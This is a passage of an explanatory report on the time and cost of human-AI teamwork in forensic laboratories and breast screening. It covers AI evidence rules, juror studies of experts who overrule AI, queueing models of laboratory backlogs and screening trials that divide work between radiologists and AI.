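Time spent defending a conclusion in court can also uncover an error that would affect many other cases. In 2016, a federal judge in New York gave a defence expert access to the code of another DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, which the city's own laboratory had developed. The expert found that the program left some data out of its calculations and that users might not notice. The laboratory maintained that this didn't make its results unreliable, though it soon moved to a different program.

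As with validation, the staff time per case is highest for small providers. Suppose a software challenge takes 300 hours of staff time and happens once every five years (both figures are invented). That comes to 3.6 minutes per case for a laboratory with 1,000 cases a year and 90 minutes per case for a practitioner with 40.

The invented laboratory would have to defend the software even if it reported the tool's result alone, so these hours are not part of its interaction cost. A laboratory that would otherwise report only its examiner's conclusion should count all of them, because without the tool it would have no software to defend.

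The defence may also ask how often the examiner and the tool, working as a team, are wrong. An examiner who testified that the team was more accurate than the tool alone would have to defend a claim that her laboratory almost certainly hadn't tested, because confirming such a small gain takes thousands of comparisons. She would be safer reporting the error rates that the laboratory had measured.

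### The US proposal on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to an expert who uses AI to reach her conclusion. It doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies, for example when a police officer who ran a face recognition search tells the jury about the match but doesn't know how the system works. To cover such cases, the federal committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would have required AI output to meet the same reliability standards as an expert's opinion.

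The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Furman lists the main objections:

- The proposed term, "machine-generated evidence", covered too many ordinary technologies.
- The rule might encourage parties to present AI output without an expert.
- It came too early, because the problem had hardly appeared in court.

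The Department of Justice agreed that the problem had not yet appeared, but federal public defenders said they were already seeing such evidence. In May 2026, the committee narrowed the rule to "artificial intelligence" and added a duty to notify the other side. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, but in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The committee then held the draft back for further study.

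Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, writes that the federal proposal "did not survive its public comment period" (abstract reproduced in Solum, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). That is true of the published version, but the committee kept working on the revised one. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee also scheduled an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns that included the burden on litigators.

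Bellin would solve the problem by treating an AI system's statements as hearsay, so courts could sort them with the rules they already use for what people say outside court. Neither idea would change much for Clarice, because as a testifying expert she already has to show under Rule 702 that her tool is reliable.

The explanatory note to the revised draft is more relevant to her, though it has no legal force. It lists points for a judge to consider, including whether the training data represent the relevant population and whether the system was validated under conditions like those of the case. It also mentions the system's records, independent testing and the other side's access to the system. A defence lawyer could ask about all of these under the existing rules. The note adds that a proponent may be able to rely on a system that nobody can fully explain if an expert describes how it was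 trained and if validation studies show a low error rate. This would suit modern voice comparison tools, which use neural networks.

### The presumption that computers work

In England and Wales, by contrast, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Before 2000, the side relying on a computer record first had to prove that the computer was working correctly. Thimbleby explains in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that the presumption saves time because courts don't need a technical examination of every system.

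In principle, it doesn't take much evidence to rebut the presumption that a computer is reliable. The side relying on the computer must then prove that it was reliable, and in a criminal trial the prosecution must prove this beyond reasonable doubt, according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*. But a defendant may have no access to the evidence needed to rebut the presumption. The Post Office used records from Horizon, a faulty accounting system that made it look as though money was missing, to prosecute people who ran local branches. The defendants couldn't show that the system was at fault, and many were wrongly convicted.

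The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) opened a review of the legal presumption about computer evidence in January 2025. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reported that a member of the House of Lords later proposed an amendment to change the presumption. A minister, Lord Stockwood, responded that work was under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion", according to the same report. The presumption was still in force at that point.

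Requiring proof that software is reliable would shift costs from defendants to whoever relies on it. Probable Futures, a research project based at Northumbria University, argues that developers and the prosecution should have to provide that proof. This would be expensive for an organisation that had never tested its software. A forensic laboratory should find it easier, because it already needs validation records and can reuse most of them in the next case.

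Courts may also expect experts to be more open about their use of AI. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, November 2026) reports that a judge gave this instruction in line with a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body. Disclosure takes little time, but the opposing lawyer learns from it what to ask about.

### How jurors judge an expert who disagrees with AI

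An expert who overrules an AI system takes a personal risk, because if she is wrong, the system's correct answer will be on record. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied this risk in an experiment published in 2025, in which 1,334 adults acted as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist. The radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain in one version and cancer in the other.

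The researchers randomly assigned people to read that an AI system had also missed the problem, that it had found the problem, or that no AI was involved. Two further groups also learned how often the system was wrong. One group read that the AI had missed the problem and that 1% of the scans it passed as normal were abnormal. The other read that the AI had found the problem and that 50% of its warnings were false alarms. The table gives the share of people who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

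| What people read about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, with error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, with error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, the share siding with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher when an AI system found the bleed the radiologist missed than when no AI was used. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. The radiologist gained no clear protection when the AI system made the same mistake, because the six-point difference could easily have been due to chance.

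Learning the error rate removed the penalty in the brain bleed case but lowered the figure by only 5.6 points in the cancer case. Bernstein suggests people tend to think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

A forensic laboratory could apply this by reporting its tool's error rates, which it has to measure anyway. But half of the system's warnings in the experiment were wrong, so it was easy to see why a radiologist might ignore one. Learning that a tool is wrong in only 4% of cases might make jurors harsher towards an examiner who overruled it. For the invented laboratory, the more relevant figure is the tool's 42% error rate when it disagrees with the examiner, which is close to the rate of wrong warnings in the experiment.

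### How the risk of blame encourages extra review

In a second experiment, published in 2026, the same research group tested whether jurors cared how often the radiologist had looked at the scan. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who found no bleeding on a brain scan that an AI system had correctly marked as abnormal. In one version the radiologist looked once, after seeing the AI result, and in the other, once before and once after.

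In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of participants found that a radiologist who read the images once had failed in the duty of care, but only 53% did when the radiologist read them twice. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the second reading protected only the radiologist.

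Reading a scan before seeing the AI result may also improve accuracy, because a wrong result can mislead a radiologist who would otherwise have been right. But the legal benefit doesn't depend on better accuracy. "While having radiologists interpret imaging twice will increase read time," Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), it should reduce liability when they miss something. Bernstein thinks each practice has to weigh the added time against the reduced liability.

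A practice might compare the cost of a second reading with the losses it avoids, as in this invented example. Suppose one scan in 20,000 leads to a trial like the one in the experiment, losing costs $1 million, and a second reading lowers the chance of losing by 22 percentage points. The practice would have to pay for a second reading of every scan, because nobody knows beforehand which one will end in a lawsuit. Each second reading would save an average of $11 in avoided losses. If it takes two minutes and a radiologist's time costs $6 a minute, it costs $12, slightly more than it saves. If such trials were twice as common, it would save $22 per scan, and the practice would have a financial reason to require it even if it never corrected a diagnosis.

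The risk of blame can also make experts too willing to agree with AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird told Penn State. A radiologist who accepts every AI warning just to be safe sends more patients for unnecessary tests, which cost money and cause anxiety.

This could remove a human-AI team's whole accuracy gain. If the examiner in the invented laboratory stopped overruling the tool for fear of cross-examination, the team would make the same 40 errors as the tool alone. The laboratory could still spend up to 102 hours a year on reconciliation.

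These experiments are stronger evidence that the procedure affects blame than of how large the effect would be in a real trial. The participants read short descriptions and answered individually, whereas real jurors hear competing experts, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case. The 22-point difference between individual answers could be larger or smaller between verdicts. Every case also involved a radiologist who had missed something, so the experiments don't show how jurors would judge one who accepted a false alarm.

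In the 2026 experiment, the radiologist who looked twice had also formed an opinion before seeing the AI result, so jurors may have valued that independence rather than the number of readings. A laboratory whose examiners already save their own conclusions before seeing the tool's result may therefore have most of the protection, and another review might add little.

Unlike these radiologists, forensic examiners usually appear as witnesses, not defendants, and a mistake is more likely to damage their credibility or the case than to make them lose a lawsuit. Jurors may react differently when an error could send an innocent person to prison. An experiment in which an examiner overrules a voice comparison tool would be a more direct test, and it could separately vary whether the examiner saved a first conclusion and whether there was an extra review.

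## What happens to waiting times when each case takes longer?

An extra review that protects an examiner in court also delays the cases queued behind it. The delay depends mainly on her utilisation, the share of her available time already taken up by incoming work. Ten extra minutes per case barely delay other cases when utilisation is low, but can add hours to the average wait when it is high.

### Why delay grows faster than workload

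If cases arrived at even intervals and all took the same time, none would wait unless utilisation passed 100%. But three cases may arrive on Monday and none for the rest of the week, and the examiner can't use a quiet Thursday for work that arrives the following Monday. A queue builds up in busy spells, and she can clear it only in her spare working time. The less of it she has, the more likely the next busy spell is to start before she has caught up.

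Queueing theory, the mathematical study of waiting lines, has a simple formula for this:

mean time in system = service time / (1 − utilisation)

The service time is how long the examiner works on an average case. The time in the system runs from a case's arrival until she finishes it, so it includes the wait. The formula follows from the average number of unfinished cases ahead of a new one, which is utilisation / (1 − utilisation), or one case at 50% utilisation and nine at 90%. The new case waits one service time for each of them and then takes one service time itself.

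The formula rests on several assumptions:

- One examiner handles the cases in the order they arrive.
- Cases arrive at random, at an average rate that doesn't depend on the length of the queue.
- Case lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are shorter than average and a few are much longer.
- The laboratory never drops a case, and conditions stay the same long enough for the average to settle.

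### One examiner in the invented laboratory

Suppose an examiner in the invented laboratory spends eight hours on a case, including the notes and the report, and her utilisation is 85%. In a working year of 1,700 hours, she receives about 181 cases. The average case takes 8 / 0.15, or about 53 working hours, to finish, and about 45 of those are spent waiting.

Reconciling her result with the tool's takes an extra 102 minutes. If she does this in every case, her average case takes 9.7 hours and her utilisation rises to 103%. More work then arrives than she can do, so the backlog keeps growing by at least five cases a year on average.

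If she reconciles only the 6% of cases in which she and the tool disagree, the extra work averages six minutes per case. Her utilisation rises to 86.1%, and the average case takes about 58 hours, almost five hours longer than before, because each extra minute holds up every case in the queue. For small changes, a minute of extra work per case adds about 1 / (1 − utilisation)² minutes to the average time per case. That is four minutes at 50% utilisation, 44 at 85% and 400 at 95%.

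| Utilisation before the change | Average time now | If she reconciles 6% of cases | If she reconciles every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 25 h |
| 70% | 27 h | 28 h | 64 h |
| 80% | 40 h | 43 h | 323 h |
| 85% | 53 h | 58 h | grows without limit |
| 95% | 160 h | 214 h | grows without limit |

Ferrario and colleagues argue that small accuracy gains in Clarice's laboratory usually come with postponed hearings and growing court backlogs. In this example, that is true if the examiner reconciles every case, but much less so if she reconciles only disagreements. The delay also depends on how busy she was before. An examiner at 50% utilisation could reconcile every case and still finish the average one in about three working days.

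### Variable cases and shared queues

Delay also depends on how much the length of cases varies. A more general result, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, takes this into account:

mean wait = service time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × (1 + v²) / 2

Here v is the standard deviation of case lengths divided by their average. In the simple formula, v is 1. If every case took exactly eight hours, v would be 0, and the average case would take 31 hours, including waiting, instead of 53. If a few very long cases raised v to 2, the average would be 121 hours, even though the examiner would have no more work in total. A rare but very long step, such as preparing for a court challenge, therefore causes more delay than its average length suggests.

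Sharing a queue shortens waits. If five examiners at 85% utilisation took cases from a single queue, the average case would take about 15 hours, because it would wait only when all five were busy. Reconciling the disagreements would raise this to 16 hours. But sharing can't help once utilisation passes 100%, and it works only if any examiner can take any case. An examiner who has to explain why she changed her conclusion can't pass that work to a colleague.

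### How much time is available for casework?

A laboratory that calculates utilisation from paid hours will underestimate it, because examiners also train, review colleagues' work and testify. Speaker's recent breakdown for digital evidence, such as phones and computers, shows that the median share of staff time was 67.6% for casework, 5.1% for technical review and 3.0% for testimony and preparing for it. An older survey of 79 laboratories covering more disciplines, West Virginia University's *Project FORESIGHT Annual Report, 2012-2013* (2014), found that the median share of time spent on casework ranged from 60% in firearms to 81% in DNA.

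If the examiner in the example could spend only 80% of her 1,700 hours on casework, she would have 1,360 hours for 181 cases that need about 1,445. Her utilisation would be 106% before she reconciled anything.

### Backlogs in real laboratories

The broadest figures come from *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020* (Brooks, 2023), a US government census of 326 crime laboratories and laboratory systems. They had about 15,600 full-time-equivalent staff and a combined budget of about $2 billion. They received 3.35 million requests in 2020 and completed 3.22 million. At the end of the year, about 710,900 requests had been open for more than 30 days. Clearing them would have taken about 11 weeks at that year's pace, with no new work coming in.

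In 2020, the backlog was 25% larger than in 2014, although the laboratories received 12% fewer requests. This was partly because some suspended work during the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2020 results still appear to be the latest available. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *2024 Census of Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories* (2025) describes plans to collect newer figures during 2025, and the bureau's form has a question on median turnaround time in each discipline.

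Project FORESIGHT already collects turnaround times. The table compares its medians for two periods, measured from the arrival of the first item of evidence to the report.

| Discipline | Turnaround, 2012–13 | Turnaround, 2024–25 | Open over 30 days, as a share of yearly cases, 2012–13 | Same share, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA casework | 67 days | 125 days | 8.9% | 18.9% |
| Firearms | 46 days | 104 days | 9.3% | 17.6% |
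| Fingerprints | 45 days | 84 days | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Drugs | 48 days | 40 days | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Blood alcohol | 18 days | 22 days | 0.5% | 2.2% |

Different laboratories took part in the two periods, so the table doesn't show how much any one laboratory slowed down. But Speaker also calculated yearly trends from 2018 to 2025, and turnaround times rose in all seven areas he tracked, even though staff became more productive. In DNA casework, requests grew by an average of 13.9% a year, cases per employee by 7.6% and staff by 5.5%. Productivity and hiring together nearly kept up with demand, yet turnaround times rose by 9.6% a year. Speaker used different kinds of average, so these trends can't be combined exactly, but they fit the pattern of a busy queue, in which a small shortfall in capacity causes a long delay.

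Staff shortages have a similar effect to extra work per case. An audit published by the Wisconsin Legislature found that the share of vacant analyst positions in the state's crime laboratories rose from 2.6% in July 2019 to 9.5% in July 2023. Over about the same period, the median turnaround time rose from 39 to 58 days. The vacancies may not explain the whole increase, since the pandemic also happened during these years.

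Waiting times can grow long when review takes up a large share of experts' time, as happened in Colorado. After the state accused a former DNA scientist of manipulating results, its laboratory had to re-examine more than 10,000 of her cases. The Sopris Sun reported that this took up about half of the DNA scientists' work in 2024. By June 2025, sexual assault kits, which hold evidence collected from victims, took an average of 570 days to process, according to Stateline's *Forensic crime labs are buckling as new technology increases demand*. A staff shortage also contributed to the delay. The average had fallen to 185 days by July 2026, but that was 74 days longer than the state had projected, Metzger (2026) reported in *Colorado's rape kit backlog is improving, but falling months behind schedule*.

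A backlog can last long after its cause has gone, because staff can work on it only in the time left over from new cases. The examiner in the example could complete about 212 cases a year and receives 181, so she would need a little over three years to clear a backlog of 100. Reconciling 6% of cases would add three or four months. Hiring clears a backlog much faster, if a laboratory can find the people. Tennessee cut its turnaround for sexual assault evidence from as much as 45 weeks to 10 weeks in about two years, and its director told lawmakers that the agency had hired 49 more scientists, according to *TBI Reduces Rape Kit Turnaround Time from 45 Weeks to 10 Weeks* (Wadhwani, 2024).

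### The work that a backlog displaces

Real backlogs don't grow forever, because laboratories eventually start refusing work. In January 2025, Oregon's state police laboratory announced that it had halted DNA analysis for all property crimes until it cleared its backlog of sexual assault kits, Stateline reported. The laboratory had 565 kits waiting at the end of 2024, according to Oregon State Police's *Department of State Police Forensic Services Report on Sexual Assault Kits* (2025). By June 2025, 474 were still waiting, and the laboratory didn't expect to finish until the end of the year.

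Oregon State Police's *OSP Forensic Services SAFE Kit and DNA Challenges* lists other work that the laboratory had given up by December 2024, when 1,893 DNA requests were waiting. Its DNA team no longer looked for older cases worth reopening, and it had paused six validations and several efficiency projects so that staff could do casework. Some of these projects might have made later cases faster, so the backlog may have delayed the work that could have reduced it.

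The same presentation mentions a significant increase in hearings on whether firearms evidence is admissible, each of which took days of preparation. This preparation took time away from casework at Oregon's laboratory when its queues were already long.

Police also hold back evidence when a laboratory is slow. Wickenheiser (2021), in *Reimagining forensic science*, explains that investigators are less likely to submit a case or an item while they are waiting for results in more important ones. This keeps the official backlog smaller, but the evidence remains untested.

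### Who is harmed by delay?

Delay can restrict the freedom of people who turn out to be innocent. Matthew Haltzman, a defence lawyer in Colorado, told Stateline that blood alcohol results in some cases took five to six months. While they waited, even clients whom the tests eventually cleared had to attend hearings, take weekly drug and alcohol tests and live under pretrial supervision. Someone held in jail until the results arrived would lose far more freedom. Neither the federal census nor Project FORESIGHT records how often that happens, so the effect of laboratory delays on detention is plausible but unmeasured.

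Courts have to wait too. Washington State Patrol's *Toxicology Laboratory Backlog Reduction Report* (2025) acknowledges "unacceptable delays" that affected court proceedings across the state and investigations of drink-driving, sexual assault and deaths. It doesn't count postponed hearings.

The most serious harm from delay is a further crime by someone the evidence could have identified. Memphis police submitted a rape kit on 21 September 2021, but the state laboratory's backlog delayed the analysis. According to Forensic Magazine's *Report Stresses Need for More Crime Labs as Demand Climbs*, the laboratory matched the DNA to Cleotha Abston-Henderson on 5 September 2022, the day searchers found the body of Eliza Fletcher, whom he had abducted and killed. An earlier match might not have led to his arrest in time, but it would have given police his name months before the murder.

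Delay can also end a case. Oregon had stopped testing DNA from most property crimes once before. The Associated Press (2019) described a burglary in which one of the suspects had left DNA behind, but the legal deadline for bringing charges passed before the sample was tested. Mike Lyttle of the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation told Stateline that testing DNA from property crimes can identify offenders before they commit more serious crimes, so giving priority to violent crime also has risks.

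Long queues may also reduce accuracy. Laboratory directors told Stateline that overworked staff can make mistakes or invent results, which could cast doubt on hundreds or thousands of cases. The hypothetical laboratory's teamwork avoids five errors a year. If the pressure of reconciling every case led its examiners to make six more errors elsewhere, the laboratory would be less accurate overall.

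### Can AI triage shorten the queue?

Many people expect AI to shorten these queues. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) argues that machine learning can find connections in minutes that would take human analysts months to find. *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* (2026) proposes that AI sort and group digital evidence before investigators check the results. This is a form of triage, which means deciding which cases or items need attention first, or at all.

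Direct evidence from forensic laboratories is weak, although the idea is reasonable and AI has reduced the number of scans that radiologists read in breast screening. The digital evidence proposal was tested on only 20 cases, and its planned comparison of the time taken by AI, people and both together had not yet been done. The Arkansas state laboratory cleared a backlog of mobile phones that had caused waits of several months, but it credited more staff and a better workflow, according to Forensic Magazine's *Arkansas Crime Lab Eliminates Digital Evidence Backlog*. Indiana reported a 19% smaller DNA backlog and a 50% increase in automated batch processing, according to Forensic Magazine's *State Police See 19% Reduction in DNA Backlog after Funding*. That suggests automation can help, although the state police also received more funding.

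Triage that only changes the order of cases doesn't shorten the average wait. Suppose the examiner at 85% utilisation always does urgent cases next, and that these make up a fifth of her work. Urgent cases are then finished in about 16 hours instead of 53, but the others take about 63, so the average stays at 53. Triage may still be well worth doing, since some cases matter more than others.

AI shortens the average time a case spends in the system only if it reduces the total time experts work, including the time they spend checking it. Suppose a triage tool lets the examiner finish 20% of her cases in three hours instead of eight. Checking the triage tool takes 15 minutes in every case, and she still reconciles the 6% of cases in which she and the voice comparison tool disagree. Her average case now takes 7.35 hours, and the simple formula gives an average time in the system of about 34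 hours, down from 53. If the triage tool could shorten only 5% of cases, below the break-even point of about 7%, the checks and reconciliation would take more time than it saved, and the queue would get longer.

AI triage can therefore shorten queues while extra review cycles lengthen them, even in the same laboratory. The net effect depends on whether more expert hours are saved across all cases than are added. The hours saved must also be those of the people cases are waiting for, who may be reviewers rather than examiners.

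Even if examiners save time on each case, waits may not stay shorter for long, because faster service attracts more work. Wickenheiser cites Speaker's estimate that the elasticity of demand is −1.29, and interprets this as police submitting 1.29 new cases for every case a laboratory clears from its backlog. This interpretation is doubtful, because an elasticity normally compares percentages rather than numbers of cases, but demand would respond strongly under either reading. If new submissions brought the examiner with the triage system back to 85% utilisation, the average case would take 49 hours, only four fewer than before. But she would complete about 16 more cases a year, some with evidence that police would otherwise have left untested.

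## Which ways of dividing the work keep costs below the gain?

An institution can reduce the cost of human-AI teamwork by changing which cases its experts review, even if the AI system stays the same. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where programmes have tried several ways of sharing the work between radiologists and AI, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that each approach missed.

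In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). If the two disagree, or in some places if either suspects cancer, colleagues settle the case in a step called arbitration or consensus. Those colleagues may then recall the woman for further tests, so a false alarm can take up experts' time in both arbitration and testing.

| Procedure | Who looks at which cases | What staff must record | Where saved time returns | Errors it tends to miss |
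|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chooses which cases get a second reader | One expert sees every case, and a second sees those with a high AI score | Score, threshold and software version for every case | Second readings and recalls | Low-scoring cases that the single expert also misses |
| AI as the second reader | One expert and the AI system assess every case | Both results, and the reason for each arbitration decision | Arbitration | Errors that both make, and correct warnings that arbitrators reject |
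| AI output shown in every case | The usual experts see every case and the AI output | Each expert's view before and after seeing the output | Checking the output, and recalls | Errors that the output leads experts to make |
| Reconciliation only on disagreement | A second expert sees only cases where the first expert and the AI system differ | Both results for every case, and an explanation for the disagreements | The second expert's work on disagreements | Errors that the expert and the AI system share |
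| Automatic handling with sampled audits | Experts see only a random sample | Logs, the sampling rule and the audit results | Audits, and rechecks after a failed one | Rare errors, and errors that auditors can't recognise |

### Letting AI choose which scans get a second reader

The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden used AI to decide which scans needed two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening...*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists saw the score from the start. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists were to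 display these marks only after finishing their own reading.

| Result | Double reading | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Screen readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Consensus meetings | 1,958 | 2,023 |
| Recalls | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| False alarms among recalls | 765 | 772 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |

Readings fell by 44%, while cancer detection rose by 29%, from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round.

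The trial's final results, published in January 2026, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*). The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

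Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed at or between screenings, compared with 73.8% without AI. The difference is statistically significant, but it may partly reflect the detection of harmless cancers, since screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while only 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. Many Swedish regions have started to introduce the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

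The 44% reduction applies to readings, which are the quickest part of the work. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) made deliberately high estimates of task times for Norway's programme. They allowed one minute for a reading, five minutes for each of two or three radiologists at a consensus meeting, and an hour for a recall. At those rates, double reading in MASAI would have taken radiologists about 3,260 hours and AI-supported screening about 2,550. The saving in hours is 22%, smaller than the reduction in readings because AI left the consensus and recall work almost unchanged.

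Reading screening mammograms also takes up little of a breast radiologist's time. In Norway the share is 9%, so replacing one of the two readers with AI would free 4.5%. More recalls could use up that time. Hovda and colleagues calculate that a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6 years of full-time work, while the AI system would save 3.3 years. On their figures, the saving disappears once the recall rate reaches about 4.9%.

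### Replacing the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a Google AI system on past scans of 50,000 women from two London centres. They replaced the second reader's original decision with the AI's, and 22 professional readers carried out the arbitrations each procedure required.

At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. The other centre already arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall, and its arbitrations rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125. Arbitrations may have risen partly because human readers are less independent of each other than of an AI. In four of the five British services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026),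 the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

Even so, Warren and colleagues estimate that replacing the second reader cut total reading time by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. At the first centre, an arbitration would have had to take about 18 times as long as a reading to cancel the saving. The recall rate didn't rise, and accuracy after arbitration was at least as good as with two human readers, within the study's margin of five percentage points. In a simulation across their five services, Kelly and colleagues found that arbitration readings rose by 60% but total reading time fell by 32%.

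Arbitration also removed most of the AI system's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI system had flagged 44 of 136 interval cancers, compared with 21 for two human readers. After arbitration, 12 remained flagged with the AI system and 8 with two human readers. The arbitrators had reason to be sceptical, because most of the AI system's warnings were false alarms. Warren and colleagues checked 84 cancers that the AI system had flagged and the arbitrators had dismissed, and found that the system had marked the wrong place in 36.

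### Adding AI to two readers

When two radiologists still read every scan, AI can improve detection but can't reduce the number of readings. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study in which both readers had AI support. On standard mammograms, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. The comparison group came from earlier screening, so other differences may explain part of the improvement.

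In the German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), AI was added as an independent third reader for 15,356 women. Consensus cases rose from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838, while the number of cancers found rose from 105 to 115. That is 86 extra consensus cases and 15 extra recalls for each additional cancer. At Hovda and colleagues' generous rates, each additional cancer took about 33 hours of radiologists' time.

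The additional cancers also seem to have been less dangerous than average. All nine invasive ones were of a type with a relatively good prognosis. The AI system missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative.

Quick reviews can make an extra reader more practical. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI study in northeast Scotland, where staff looked again at 1,345 scans that the AI system flagged after two radiologists had decided against a recall. They recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. About 90% of the reviews took a minute or less, often because earlier scans showed that nothing had changed. Each additional cancer required about 122 reviews but only five recalls.

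### What the procedures cost

*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) simulated the lifetime costs and health of women invited to screening from age 50. It measured health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. The table compares each strategy with double reading.

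| Strategy | Change in cost per woman | Change in QALYs per woman |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist and AI | −£31 | +0.00019 |
| Two radiologists and AI | +£73 | +0.00023 |
| AI alone | −£160 | +0.00009 |

Two radiologists with AI produced the best health outcomes but cost about £317,000 per QALY gained, far above the £20,000 threshold that Hill and Roadevin used. Compared with one radiologist with AI, adding a second radiologist costs £104 more per woman and gains about 0.00004 QALYs, roughly 20 minutes of healthy life. That comes to about £2.6 million per QALY.

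AI alone was the most cost-effective strategy because it was so cheap, but its effect on health is uncertain and could be a small loss.

The savings depend heavily on the model's staffing cost of £25.11 per reading. Radiologists in the model earn about £114,000 a year, or roughly £1.50 a minute on Norwegian working hours, and de Vries and colleagues put an average reading at 59 seconds. The £25.11 also covers arbitration and temporary staff, but it still seems high. If a reading cost £2 or £3, removing one would save less than the AI system costs, which is about £6 per scan. Two radiologists with AI would still cost more than double reading, because this adds the system without removing a reader.

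Better figures may come from EDITH, a British trial planned to include nearly 700,000 women. In "Real potential but not a quick fix", the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the technology won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Reconciling only the disagreements

GEMINI also simulated a procedure in which AI replaces the second radiologist only when the AI and the first radiologist both find nothing suspicious. This would have reduced human readings by 37% and recalls by 12%, while finding every cancer that double reading found.

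De Vries and colleagues then combined this procedure with the extra review of scans that only the AI system had flagged. The combination found 10.4% more cancers than double reading with almost the same number of recalls. It saved 31% of the readings if one person did each extra review, 25% with two people and 19% with three. The simulation assumes that radiologists would read just as carefully if they knew that AI might be the only second reader.

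A forensic laboratory could save far more time per case, because a voice comparison takes hours. In the earlier invented example, blind verification by a second examiner takes 300 minutes per case, or 5,000 hours a year for 1,000 cases. Sending only the 60 disagreements to a second examiner and then reconciling them would take 402 hours.

But the second examiner would no longer have a chance to catch the 15 errors that the first examiner and the tool both make. If she would have caught five of them, the laboratory would save about 920 hours for each additional error it missed.

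### Why agreement hides shared errors

The rate at which two results agree doesn't show how often they are right. The invented laboratory's examiner and tool agree in 940 cases (94%) and are both wrong in 15 of them. The agreement rate would be the same if they were both wrong in none of those cases, or in 100. The laboratory can't use its case files to tell these situations apart, because matching results look the same whether they are right or wrong.

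Screening programmes can track later diagnoses to find some of the errors that the reader and the AI share. In Warren and colleagues' data, the first reader and the AI system both cleared about 39,800 scans. About 250 of those women, or one in 160, were diagnosed with breast cancer within 39 months of the scan. Many of these cancers were probably invisible or absent at the time of the scan, so the number of real shared errors is lower.

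Two human readers both missed 115 of the 136 interval cancers, while the first reader and the AI system both missed 92. Replacing one of two similar readers with a different kind of reader can therefore reveal errors that the original pair would have shared, but it can't show how many errors remain.

A forensic laboratory rarely finds out later whether a voice match was correct, and a conviction based partly on the match is poor evidence that it was. To estimate how often its experts and the AI make the same error, the laboratory needs test recordings whose speakers it knows.

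### Deciding when to pass a case to a person

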